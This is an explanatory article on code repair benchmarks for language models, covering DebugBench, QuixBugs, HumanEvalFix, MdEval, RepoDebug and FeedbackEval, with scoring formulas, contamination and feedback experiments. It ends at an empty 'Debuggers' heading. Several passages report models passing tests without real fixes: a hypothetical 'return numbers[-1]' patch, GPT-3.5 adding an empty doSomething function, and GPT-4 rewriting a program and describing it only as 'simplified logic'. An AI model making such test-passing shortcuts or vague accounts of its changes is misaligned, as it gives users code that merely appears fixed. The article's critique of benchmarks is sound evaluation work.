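# Benchmarks for code repair by language models, from DebugBench to SWE-bench: what they measure and what they leave out

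## What a code repair benchmark consists of

A code repair benchmark is a set of faulty programs and a way to check whether a proposed fix works. Researchers give each program to a language model and report the share it fixes. The benchmarks differ greatly in scale. For *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert errors into short working programs. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that people reported in real software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the scores also inform its deployment and safety decisions, so a flawed benchmark can give a false picture of how capable, and how risky, a model is.

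### Bugs, patches and tests

A bug is a mistake in a program's text that makes the program do something its author did not intend. Tian and colleagues define this formally using the set R of all pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the output the program should produce. The program has a bug if, for at least one pair in R, it turns x into something other than y. A repair is a change that makes the program produce the correct output for every pair in R.

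The following function, in the programming language Python, ought to return the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        if numbers[i] > best:
            best = numbers[i]
    return best
```

The function takes the first number as the highest so far, then goes through the list and switches to any higher number. The mistaken `- 1` in the third line stops the search one place too early, so the function never checks the last number. Programmers call this an off-by-one error.

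A patch is a set of line changes to existing code, offered as the fix. Here the right patch removes one line (marked with a minus sign at the left edge) and puts another in its place (marked with a plus):

```
-    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
+    for i in range(len(numbers)):
```

Many benchmarks keep a human-written fix, called the gold patch, as the reference answer and use tests to check other answers. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer, and a test suite is a collection of tests. Suppose the function `largest`, which should return the largest number in a list, is tested on `[6, 6]`, `[2, 7]` and `[1, 5, 9]`. The faulty version returns 6, 2 and 5, so it gets only the first right, by luck. The tests with `[2, 7]` and `[1, 5, 9]` are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the faulty code and pass once the gold patch is applied. The test with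 `[6, 6]` is a pass-to-pass test, which passes both before and after the gold patch and is used to catch patches that break something that worked.

### Five choices

To turn this function into a benchmark task, the benchmark's designers have to decide where the bug comes from, how much code the model sees, what feedback it gets, how many attempts it has, and what counts as fixed.

The bug can have several origins. Benchmark builders could implant it by adding the `- 1` to a working version of `largest`. They could search a real project's history for a change that deleted a stray `- 1`, and use the code from just before that change. Or they could ask a model to write `largest` from scratch, run the tests on its answers, and keep one that failed. Implanting gives the most control over the number and kind of bugs, and it works on code too recent to be in a model's training data. The usual complaint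 is that implanted bugs are unrealistic. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), an early trial of repair tools, set the standard that a good dataset has real bugs from large applications rather than seeded bugs in small programs. Bugs from project history meet that standard, but their fixes are often public and years old, so they may be in the training data. A model's own failed attempts are also real mistakes, though perhaps not ones a person would make.

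`largest` is only six lines long, so there is little to search. Real faults occur in much larger programs, and people have to find and understand them before they can fix them. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) gave 12 practitioners 27 real bugs from two widely used programs of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. For each bug, the participants received a short report, the source code and a failing test. They had to identify the faulty statements, explain how the error came about, and write a patch. They reported spending an average of 32 minutes on the diagnosis and 16 on the patch. Their explanations typically referred to three or four separate stretches of code, often in different functions or files. A benchmark that gives the model only the faulty function therefore removes much of the diagnosis, which took people most of their time. Some benchmarks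 have an oracle setting, which removes part of the search by giving the model the files that the gold patch edits.

Feedback is information about a failure. For `largest`, it could be just a statement that the function has a bug, a report that the list 2, 7 gave 2 instead of 7, the full text of all three tests, or a complaint from a user whose highest score goes missing whenever it comes last. SWE-bench gives the model only a user's complaint and the code. It grades the patch with hidden tests, which the model does not see. Hiding them matters because a model that has read the tests can fit its patch to those particular inputs.

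With a single attempt per task, the score is simply the share of tasks solved. Many benchmarks allow more, and report pass@k, the share of tasks solved within k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by letting the model make n attempts at each task, counting the number c that pass the tests, and averaging over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

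The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. If a model makes 10 attempts at `largest` and 3 of them pass, its pass@1 on this task is 30% and its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A model's score can depend heavily on k. Codex, the model built by Chen and colleagues, solved 28.8% of a set of small programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

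A high pass@100 is of limited use unless somebody can tell which attempt is correct. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts, but 44.5% when Chen and colleagues picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also describes the opposite measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

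An agent is a model that runs in a loop in which it can read files, edit them and run commands, so it can work on a problem step by step within a single attempt. For example, it could run `largest` on a list of its own, see the wrong answer, change the code and run it again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, limits the attempts and collects the patch. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks.

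A benchmark also needs a way to decide whether a bug is fixed. Comparing the text of a patch with the gold patch takes little compute but works badly. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference answer more closely than right ones did. Böhme and colleagues found that 18 of the 27 bugs they studied had at least one correct human fix that differed in concept from the original developer's. Most benchmarks therefore run tests, which cover only some of the pairs in R.

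Suppose a model replaces the whole body of `largest` with `return numbers[-1]`, which is Python for "return the last number".

| List | Right answer | Faulty code | Gold patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 (test) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 7 (test) | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 1, 5, 9 (test) | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 9, 5, 1 (no test) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The numbers in the three test lists never decrease, so the last number is always the largest. The wrong patch passes every test but breaks a case that the faulty code handled correctly. Professionals make this kind of mistake too. Of the 290 patches that Böhme and colleagues collected, 282 (97%) passed the test that had been failing, but two researchers who reviewed the code judged only 182 (63%) correct. Of the 108 wrong patches, 60 broke something that had worked before.

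OpenAI calls tests that check too little "low-coverage" tests. Overly strict tests have the opposite fault. They reject correct fixes because they depend on details that the task never stated. For example, a fourth test for `largest` would be overly strict if it required an exact error message for an empty list and the task didn't specify that message.

The three tests don't measure speed. A patch that sorts the list and then returns the last item gives the right answer for every list of numbers, but sorting a long list takes longer than going through it once. This patch and the gold patch both pass the tests. To distinguish them, a benchmark needs a performance gate, which is a minimum speed that the repaired program must reach. CUDABeaver, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, has one.

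### Defects4J, QuixBugs and HumanEvalFix

Repair benchmarks are older than language models that can program. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) collected 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs, each with a test suite that exposes the bug. The collection was built for research on software testing, but within a year researchers were using it to try out automatic repair tools. In 2017, Lin, Koppel and colleagues published *QuixBugs*, a set of 40 short programs in both Python and Java, each with a bug on a single line. The programs came from a contest run by the startup Quixey, in which human programmers won $100 if they found the fix within one minute. Four of the bugs are off-by-one errors, like the one in `largest`. *A comprehensive study of automatic program repair on the QuixBugs benchmark* tried ten repair tools on the set, and together they found patches that passed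 the tests for 16 of the 40 programs. The study also looked for "overfitting" patches, which pass the tests but are still wrong.

HumanEvalFix is based on HumanEval, the set of 164 small problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote a bug by hand into the solution to each problem in six programming languages, for a total of 984 bugs. Each faulty solution still runs but fails at least one test. The model receives the faulty function and its tests and has to return a corrected function. HumanEvalFix has become a common benchmark, as *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) notes.

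HumanEvalFix also made it possible to compare repair with code generation on the same problems. In generation, the model writes code from a description, while in repair it has to fix the faulty part of mostly correct code that somebody else wrote. GPT-4, the strongest model that Muennighoff and colleagues tested in 2023, solved 86.6% of the Python problems when it generated code and 47.0% when it repaired it. Models often returned the faulty function unchanged or added new bugs, and they had the most trouble with bugs that had to be fixed by deleting something. The gap between the two scores probably makes repair look harder than it is, because models were given a written description of the problem for generation but only the tests for repair. Muennighoff and colleagues also ran repair with the description in place of the tests, and call that version easier.

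By then the older sets had a problem with contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam, and reports that models have memorised answers from SWE-bench Verified too. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) checked 83 benchmarks against the training data of StarCoder, one of the few models whose makers have published that data. They found all 40 QuixBugs programs in it, but only 2 of 483 bugs from Defects4J.

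That result does not rule out leakage of Defects4J. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) looked for whole projects instead of single bugs, and found 80% of the Defects4J projects in The Stack, the public code collection from which StarCoder's training data came. Both results can be true, since a copy of a project need not include the corrected file. But when Ramos and colleagues gave an older model, codegen-multi, the opening lines of one corrected Defects4J function, it reproduced the next lines word for word, including the programmers' comments. The newer Llama 3.1 models showed few such signs of memorization. Zhou and colleagues found that a StarCoder model's pass@1 on APPS, a set of code-writing problems, was 4.9 times as high on leaked problems as on the others, though some of that difference may come from the leaked problems being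 easier.

HumanEvalFix offered partial protection against leakage because many developers already filtered HumanEval out of their training data, though Muennighoff and colleagues warn that this may not hold for GPT-4. *ConDefects* (2023) introduced a new set of bugs because of the leakage problem. It criticized a set similar to HumanEvalFix, also built on HumanEval, because the problems had been public since 2021 and the bugs were artificial.

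The earlier benchmarks were also small. Tian and colleagues found that earlier studies of debugging by language models used between 40 and 151 test cases. With 40 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is too wide to rank similar models, let alone to show which kinds of bug a model handles badly. To address both leakage and small size, Tian and colleagues made 4,253 buggy programs from code that was newer than the training data of the GPT models they tested. The older sets are still in use. *DebugRepair* (2026) reports results on Defects4J and QuixBugs, and adds a newer set to reduce the risk of leakage.

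## DebugBench: bugs written into short programs

Tian and colleagues built DebugBench from solutions on LeetCode, a website where people practise programming on set problems. LeetCode's online judge runs every submitted solution on a collection of tests for that problem. DebugBench could therefore take both its correct programs and its way of grading repairs from LeetCode.

### Making the bugs

DebugBench started with 3,206 solutions by LeetCode users, written in C++, Java and Python. They averaged 468 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each solution had to pass all the tests for its problem and date from July 2022 or later, after the official September 2021 end of the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the study's two main models.

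Tian and colleagues then had GPT-4 write the bugs. They gave it a correct program and the name of a bug type, such as "missing colons" or "undefined methods", and asked for a version of the program with a bug of that type and a 15-word explanation. They also told it not to comment on the bug in the code. To make programs with two, three or four bugs, they combined single bugs by a fixed rule, much as programmers' tools merge several people's changes to the same file. The GPT-4 calls for this step cost about $124.

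GPT-4 did not always follow the prompt, so an automatic filter checked the altered programs. A program passed only if it failed at least one test, its comments did not hint at the bug, and the explanation matched the requested bug type. Of 3,000 altered programs, 79.2% passed.

Finally, three experienced programmers checked 180 cases by hand. They judged whether the bug caused the intended fault and matched its label, whether the program was free of personal data, and whether the bug resembled those found in practice. They found that 92.1% of the cases met all three criteria. Lack of realism was the most common failing. In one rejected program, GPT-4 had produced an "undefined object" by using a variable named `undefined`. If the sample is representative, more than 300 of the 4,253 finished tasks fail at least one criterion.

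The tasks fall into four categories:

- **Syntax** (761 tasks): the code breaks the grammar of the language, for instance through a missing bracket.
- **Reference** (684 tasks): the code refers to something that does not exist, such as an undefined function or a position beyond the end of a list.
- **Logic** (590 tasks): the code usually runs but computes the wrong thing.
- **Multiple** (2,218 tasks): the code has two, three or four bugs.

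### One task in full

One of the Python problems gives a list of numbers and asks for the leftmost position where the numbers before it add up to the same total as the numbers after it. If no position qualifies, the answer is −1. In the list 2, 3, −1, 8, 4, the numbers before the 8 add up to 4, and the only number after it is 4. The answer is therefore the position of the 8, which is 3 because Python counts positions from 0.

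A LeetCode user had solved this by cutting the list in half again and again. The prompt asked GPT-4 for a "variable error", and GPT-4 returned a faulty program. The version below has clearer names and layout but works in the same way:

```
class Solution:
    def findMiddleIndex(self, nums):
        def search(start, end, before, after):
            if start == end - 1:
                return start if before == after else -1
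            mid = (start + end) // 2
            left = sum(nums[start:mid])
            right = sum(nums[mid:end])
            found = search(start, mid, before, after + left)
            if found != -1:
                return found
            return search(mid, end, before + left, after)
        return search(0, len(nums), 0, 0)
```

Here `start` and `end` mark the two ends of the stretch that the program is examining. `before` is the sum of everything to the left of that stretch, and `after` is the sum of everything to the right. When the program moves into the left half, the right half falls outside the stretch, so its sum belongs in `after`. The faulty version adds the sum of the left half instead, and for the list above it returns −1. The repair changes one word:

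```
-            found = search(start, mid, before, after + left)
+            found = search(start, mid, before, after + right)
```

The model under test receives a prompt stating that the code is faulty and must write out the whole corrected program rather than a patch, with an explanation of fewer than 20 words. LeetCode's judge then runs the program on one to three public tests and 8 to 100 hidden tests.

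### The score and how to average it

DebugBench reports a pass rate, which Tian and colleagues define in this way (with slightly tidied notation):

$$\text{PR} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\bigwedge_{j}\left[a_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^j) = y_i^j\right]$$

There are n tasks, and θᵢ* is the model's repaired version of program i. The bracket equals 1 if that program's output on test input x matches the correct output y, and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol ⋀ means "and", so a task counts as 1 only if the program passes every test. A model that fixes only three of a program's four bugs therefore scores 0 on that task.

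In January 2024 the reported pass rates were 75.0% for GPT-4 and 62.1% for GPT-3.5. These figures differ slightly from the results of the formula, which weights every task equally. The study lists a score and a number of tasks for each of 18 bug types, so readers can recalculate the overall rates. The table below groups the types into the four categories. The last column shows how many attempts by human programmers succeeded.

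| Category | Tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 761 | 88.2% | 76.7% | 82 of 84 |
| Reference | 684 | 79.9% | 69.5% | 44 of 48 |
| Logic | 590 | 70.0% | 54.9% | 39 of 48 |
| Multiple | 2,218 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 28 of 36 |
| All tasks, equal weight | 4,253 | 70.6% | 57.0% | |
| Mean of the four categories | | 75.0% | 62.0% | |

GPT-4 repaired about 3,004 of the 4,253 programs, or 70.6%. The unweighted mean of its repair rates in the four categories is (88.2 + 79.9 + 70.0 + 61.9) / 4 = 75.0%, so the headline figures are probably means over categories. Averaging by category raises both scores by about five points, because programs with several bugs are the hardest and make up 52% of the tasks but only a quarter of the mean. An unweighted mean over the 18 bug types would give GPT-4 77.8%.

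None of these averages is the natural one, because each depends on the mix of bugs, which Tian and colleagues chose. They made so many tasks with several bugs to get enough examples of each combination of types, not because half of all faulty programs have several bugs. The category scores are more useful, and they show that GPT-4 was much better at repairing syntax errors than logic errors.

GPT-4 repaired programs with several bugs more often than its score on programs with one bug would predict. It repaired 80.1% of the programs with one bug. If its chance of fixing each bug were 80.1% regardless of the others, it would fully repair 64% of programs with two bugs, 51% with three and 41% with four. It actually repaired 70.7%, 58.9% and 55.9%. The most likely reason is that a model that understands a program well enough to fix one bug can usually fix the others too, although the mix of bug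 types may also contribute.

Tian and colleagues also had the two models write solutions to the same problems from scratch. Fixing a syntax or reference bug was usually easier than writing the program, while fixing logic bugs or several bugs at once could be just as hard. On HumanEvalFix, repair was harder than writing for GPT-4, probably in part because that benchmark has no syntax errors.

### People and open models

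Three programmers with over four years' experience each tried to repair 72 programs, and they succeeded in 193 of 216 attempts, or 89%. The fairest comparison is with GPT-4's 77.8%, since the people tried 12 programs of each type. The gap is probably not due to chance, but 12 attempts are too few to show who is better at any single type. For example, the people repaired 9 of 12 variable errors, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 47% to 91%, and GPT-4's 63.1% falls within that range.

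The programmers could run the code, pause it and write their own tests, while the models had to answer without running anything. But the programmers needed about 20 minutes per bug, compared with less than 10 seconds for the models.

The first version of the study also gave a score of 0% to three open models (models that anyone can download and run), including two versions of Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. It suggested that the models had seen too little debugging in training. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (Majdoub and Ben Charrada, 2024), published later that year, points to a simpler explanation. It tested five open models on all 4,253 tasks, and most of the models surrounded the repaired program with explanatory text. LeetCode's judge tries to run that text as code and rejects the whole answer. When a script extracted the program first, the five models scored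 between 44% and 67%. DeepSeek-Coder, with 33 billion parameters, scored highest and beat GPT-3.5's published score.

The commercial models probably also lost some points because of formatting. In one example from Tian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 appears to repair an unclosed string correctly, but the program fails to compile when judged, apparently because the explanation is still attached to the end of the code. In a later revision of the study, Tian and colleagues add DeepSeek-Coder, which scored close to the commercial models, and note that Mixtral, another open model, failed some tasks because of wrong formatting.

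When Majdoub and Ben Charrada repeated the C++ part of the test, the scores changed by up to three points, so smaller differences between models mean little. Their results are still among the most recent for the full set, and scores for newer models seem scarce. Such scores would also be hard to interpret, because DebugBench and its correct solutions have been public on GitHub since January 2024, and models trained after that may have seen the answers.

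### When error messages help

In another experiment, the models received the messages LeetCode produced when it ran the faulty program. These messages raised the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on syntax and reference bugs but lowered them on logic bugs.

The examples in the study suggest why. For a program with a missing bracket, the message was "Line 3: SyntaxError: '(' was never closed", which gives both the place and the cause of the error. The logic example is a function that should compute a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n, by multiplying n by the factorial of n − 1. The bug changes n − 1 to n + 1, so the function calls itself with ever larger numbers until it runs out of memory. The message reports a "stack-overflow" and a series of memory addresses. An experienced programmer would take "stack overflow" as a sign that a function keeps calling itself, but the message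 doesn't identify the plus sign as the cause.

Tian and colleagues conclude that such details are often too low-level to help with logic bugs and may distract the model. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for example by giving the models an irrelevant message of the same length. Many logic bugs also produce a wrong answer without crashing the program. The experiment tried only one kind of feedback, while FeedbackEval, a later benchmark, compares several.

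Scores rose more clearly when the models could give up to nine answers to each logic task and needed only one to be correct. Most of the gain came between the first attempt and the fourth.

### Are the bugs realistic?

To answer the complaint that implanted bugs are artificial, Tian and colleagues compared theirs with the bugs in QuixBugs. They paired each QuixBugs program with five random DebugBench programs that had the same language and bug type. They then used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to judge which bug in each pair was more likely to occur in practice, with the option of a tie. By this measure, the two sets were similarly realistic.

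This is weak evidence. One of the judges, GPT-4, had written the DebugBench bugs itself, and no person took part in the comparison. QuixBugs is also a weak standard for realism, because its programs are contest puzzles, not working software. The comparison only matched bugs of the same type, so it could not show whether the mix of types is realistic. QuixBugs programs run, so the comparison can hardly have covered the 761 syntax tasks. Those tasks are the least realistic in one respect, because a compiler or code editor normally catches a missing bracket before anyone else sees the program.

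Some of the bugs are odd. In a program about daily temperatures, GPT-4 inserted a call to an undefined function named `doSomething`. GPT-3.5 repaired this by adding an empty function with that name, and the program passed all the tests, although the sensible repair was to delete the call. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic bugs may not reflect the complexity of real ones.

### What DebugBench leaves out

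A DebugBench program is a single class, usually a few dozen lines long, meant to solve a self-contained puzzle. The model doesn't have to search a project for the right file, and no user describes what went wrong. The model is also told from the start that there is a bug. The score therefore measures little of the work of diagnosing a bug.

DebugBench checks speed only through LeetCode's judge, which rejects programs that exceed a time limit. This excludes very slow methods, but a repaired program can often run several times slower than the original and still pass. The study does not discuss the limit, and its formula for the pass rate does not include running time.

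One of the printed examples shows how a large change can go unnoticed. The original program sorts a list and then uses binary search, a fast method that halves the search range at every step. The implanted bug overwrites some entries of the list too early. GPT-4 did not just correct that mistake. It rewrote much of the program and described the change as "simplified logic". The judge recorded a running time of 4 milliseconds, but the score depends only on the outputs, and GPT-4 got full credit. (The Precise Debugging Benchmark sets out to tell repairs from rewrites of this kind.)

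### DebugEval, MdEval and RepoDebug

Three later benchmarks use similar bugs but also test whether the model can find and name them. *COAST* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DebugEval, which has 5,712 tasks of four kinds. The model locates a bug by picking the faulty line from four candidates, and identifies it by picking one of the four DebugBench categories. In "code recognition", it is shown a correct and a faulty version of a program in both orders, and must pick the faulty one each time for the answer to count. The fourth kind is ordinary repair. The locating and identifying tasks reuse DebugBench programs, while the repair tasks use mistakes that people made on AtCoder, a programming contest site.

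The best model on average, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, located 87.2% of the bugs and recognised the faulty version in 92.0% of the pairs. It named the right category in only 59.4% of cases and repaired 64.0% of the AtCoder programs. The much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B located 27.5% of the bugs, little better than chance, and put almost every bug in the logic category. It still repaired 40.6% of the AtCoder programs.

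The AtCoder tasks also allow a rough check on whether people's bugs are harder to repair than implanted ones. In Majdoub and Ben Charrada's test, the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder repaired 67% of the DebugBench programs but only 50.5% of the AtCoder programs. Llama 3 70B fell from 59% to 44.9%. GPT-3.5, however, scored about 57% on both if every DebugBench task is weighted equally. The problems, the prompts and the mix of bug types all differ between the two sets, so the two models' lower AtCoder scores may have little to do with who made the mistakes.

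MdEval (Liu, Chai and colleagues, *MDEVAL*, 2024) covers 20 programming languages, up from three in DebugBench. Thirteen computer science graduates wrote its problems, tests, solutions and faulty code, based on programs from GitHub, so the bugs are still implanted, but by people instead of a model. The 47 bug types include some that exist in only one language, such as a missing `mut` in Rust, the keyword that allows a variable to change. The benchmark has 1,299 tasks each for repairing, locating and identifying bugs.

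OpenAI's o1-mini had the best scores for repairing bugs (72.9%) and locating them (68.1%). No model identified the correct bug type, out of 47, more than 37.0% of the time. Most models were worse at locating bugs than at repairing them, even though a repair has to change the right place. A model may be able to rewrite a program correctly without identifying which part was wrong. Repair scores did rise when the prompt included the bug's location.

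The MdEval average obscures even larger differences than the DebugBench average. o1-mini repaired 98.6% of the Rust programs and 90.2% of the Python programs, but only 5.2% of the HTML pages. The best HTML score, 22.4%, came from a model with only 9 billion parameters that was far weaker overall. When the strongest models do that badly in a simple language, the tests may be at fault, for instance by rejecting correct repairs.

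*RepoDebug* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses code from 63 real GitHub projects in eight languages, rather than puzzles, and implants 22 types of bug by rule. Its software parses a file into a syntax tree, a diagram of the file's grammatical structure, then picks a suitable spot and changes it, for example by swapping one function name for another. The test set has 5,438 tasks. The model has to detect whether there is a bug, identify its type and line number, and write the corrected line.

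Scores on RepoDebug are very low, with the best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, having a pass@1 of between 4.1% in Go and 17.1% in C#. Much of the reason is the scoring rule, which counts a fix to a line only if the model gave that line's number correctly. On syntax errors, Claude gave the right line in 11.2% of cases and had a pass@1 of 9.8%, so it repaired most of the bugs it located. RepoDebug notes that models sometimes wrote a correct fix but gave the wrong line number, so the low scores partly reflect trouble with counting lines.

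RepoDebug also tests less of a project than its name suggests, because the model sees only the file with the bug, even when the bug involves other files, such as an import of the wrong component. Over half of the tasks are syntax errors, and only about 5% of the inserted bugs let the program compile and start without failing immediately. For the rest, a programmer would get an error message on the first run, but the models were not given one.

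## FeedbackEval: what different kinds of feedback are worth

DebugBench tested one kind of feedback, the messages from LeetCode's judge, which helped with some bugs and hurt performance on others. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of feedback on the same faulty programs.

The first version of the benchmark, from April 2025, has 394 Python tasks. Of these, 164 come from HumanEval and 230 from CoderEval, whose functions are taken from real projects and depend on the code around them. Dai and colleagues made 3,736 faulty versions of the correct solutions. They changed some by rule, for example by swapping one operator for another, and had GPT-4o-mini put subtle mistakes into others. They also had GPT-4o-mini solve the problems from scratch and kept the failed attempts. The latest version, from February 2026, adds 178 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, each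 fixable within a single function, which brings the total to 572 tasks and 3,914 faulty versions.

The model receives the faulty function, a description of what the function should do, some information about the surrounding code, and one kind of feedback. It returns a revised function, which counts as repaired if it passes the task's tests.

### One bug, six kinds of feedback

The first version of FeedbackEval had four kinds of feedback, named "test", "compiler", "human" and "simple". The latest has six and drops the word "human", which was misleading because GPT-4o-mini wrote that feedback. The table uses the latest names and scores, with each score averaged over five models. The middle column shows what each kind of feedback could look like for the faulty function `largest`, which never checks the last number in a list.

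| Feedback | Example for `largest` | Repaired at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | The test, compiler, minimal and LLM-Expert texts together | 63.6% |
| LLM-Expert | "The loop stops one place early and skips the last number. Let it cover the whole list." | 62.9% |
| Test | `assert largest([2, 7]) == 7` failed: the function returned 2 | 57.9% |
| Minimal | "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
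| Compiler | "Missing function docstring" | 49.2% |
| LLM-Skilled | "The function may crash on an empty list. Consider adding a check." | 48.8% |

A model writes both the LLM-Skilled and the LLM-Expert advice, but it gets the correct solution only for the expert kind. The "compiler" feedback comes from tools such as the linter pylint, which checks for likely errors and poor style without running the program. A linter can find an undefined name but not the stray `- 1` in `largest`, which is valid Python.

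Every condition in FeedbackEval includes some feedback, so the natural baseline is the bare request to fix the code. Compared with that, test output improved results by 4.8 percentage points and expert advice by 9.8. Dai and colleagues describe the benefit of compiler feedback as moderate, but the models did 3.9 points worse with it than with the bare request. Unaided advice from a model led to slightly worse results than compiler feedback. Combining four kinds of feedback improved results by only 0.7 points over expert advice alone.

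An example from the first version shows how feedback can mislead. The faulty program passed too many arguments to the function `_create_signature_hash`. The test output included a traceback, the record of where a program failed. It pointed to the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. The linter flagged unused arguments, and the model tidied those up but left the error in place. The written advice covered several other matters, including how the program imported a cryptographic key, and the model responded with a more complicated program that still had the original error. After the bare request, the model made a superficial change that didn't fix the error.

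The choice of model mattered about as much as the kind of feedback. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 63.4%, Claude 3.5 59.2%, GPT-4o 54.5%, Qwen2.5 51.4% and GLM-4 51.1%. The source of the task mattered far more. In the first version, Claude 3.5 repaired 83.2% of the HumanEval programs and 38.4% of the CoderEval ones.

The tests that produce the test feedback also grade the repair, so the score for this kind of feedback doesn't show whether the repair would pass hidden tests.

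### More rounds

Dai and colleagues also let models try three times, with new feedback of the same kind after each failure. In the first version, which used all the HumanEval problems and 100 from CoderEval, GPT-4o with test feedback rose from 86.6% to 92.1% and then 93.9% on HumanEval. On CoderEval it rose from 42.7% to 45.8% and then 46.9%.

Averaged over the five models and both sets, the two extra rounds added about 5.5 points with test feedback, 4.5 of them in the second round. Part of this gain comes from simply having more attempts, since the extra rounds also added about 2.5 points with the bare request, where the only new information is that the last answer was wrong. That leaves roughly 3 points for the content of the test output. Dai and colleagues ran this experiment only once per setting, so differences of a point or two between kinds of feedback could be noise.

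### The replication and the Java extension

*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, September 2026) repeated part of the first version of FeedbackEval with two of the same models. It reused the original faulty programs and feedback texts, so it tested whether the models would respond the same way, not whether newly written feedback would have the same effect.

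| Feedback (first version's names) | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, replication | Claude 3.5, original | Claude 3.5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 61.7% | 60.4% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| Simple | 58.2% | 57.5% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Compiler | 55.6% | 54.1% | 58.9% | 55.9% |
| Human | 50.1% | 50.2% | 55.8% | 56.0% |

Test feedback again came first for both models, and the bare request came second. The biggest change was in Claude's score with linter output, which fell 3 points to match its score with the "human" advice.

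In the replication, test feedback lost its lead on HumanEval and widened it on CoderEval. The overall scores understate this change because they are plain averages of the scores on the two sets. On HumanEval, GPT-4o had originally scored 85.6% with test output and 81.0% with the bare request. In the replication, it repaired 129 of the 164 programs with test output and 130 with the bare request. On CoderEval, the lead of test output grew from 2.4 points to 6.4.

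The findings about prompts were less stable. Removing the description of the function had lowered Claude's score in the original study, but in the replication it raised the score from 49.5% to 51.6%. This experiment used about 100 programs, so the increase amounts to two programs. Lalonde and colleagues could not repeat the three-round experiment, because Dai and colleagues had not published which 100 CoderEval tasks they used.

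For the Java extension, Lalonde and colleagues took 50 CoderEval tasks in Java and had GPT-4o-mini make two faulty versions of each, one with a logic bug and one that would not compile. The same model then tried to repair them.

| Feedback | Logic bugs repaired | Compile errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 43 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Test | 41 of 50 | not used |
| Compiler | not used | 47 of 50 |
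| Human (written by GPT-4o-mini) | 37 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

The advantage of test output did not reappear. For the logic bugs, no two types of feedback differed by a statistically significant amount. For the compile errors, compiler messages and the bare request both did significantly better than the written advice, but did not differ significantly from each other.

This does not show that tests are less useful in Java. Lalonde and colleagues had converted the tests into checks that a condition is true, which give little detail when they fail, while the Python test tool usually prints the values involved. The bugs were probably also easy for the model, since it had written them itself. A bare request already succeeded 86% of the time, which left little room for better feedback to help.

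### When the feedback contains the diagnosis

The gap between the two kinds of written advice is 14.1 points, and they differ mainly in whether the writer had seen the correct solution. Most of the value of "expert" feedback therefore probably comes from having seen that solution. A real expert reviewer has to work out what is wrong from the code, whereas LLM-Expert feedback simulates a colleague who has already fixed the bug and is describing the fix.

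*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used the same method in a benchmark for writing code over several rounds. GPT-4o compared the model's program with the reference solution and wrote advice. With this advice and compiler messages, GPT-4 rose from 46.0% on its first attempt to 92.5% after ten rounds. CodeLlama-7B, a much weaker model, rose from 21.8% to 55.2%, higher than GPT-4's first attempt. Han and colleagues checked that the advice did not leak the reference code, but advice can give away a repair without quoting code. For example, "Let the loop cover the whole list" is enough to determine the patch for `largest`.

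Recent agents are very good at fixing bugs that someone else has diagnosed. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) has 200 tasks in which agents must find and fix bugs in real web applications. When given a detailed description of the bug instead of an open-ended request, all five agents tested passed about 96% of the tasks.

A score with expert feedback therefore mainly measures how well a model turns a diagnosis into working code. That skill is useful in an assistant whose user knows what is wrong, but the score is a poor guide to how the model would do with only a vague complaint. It also makes little sense to compare the score with one from a benchmark where the model has to find the fault. Test output is a fairer kind of help because it shows a symptom and the model still has to find the cause.

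### Debuggers

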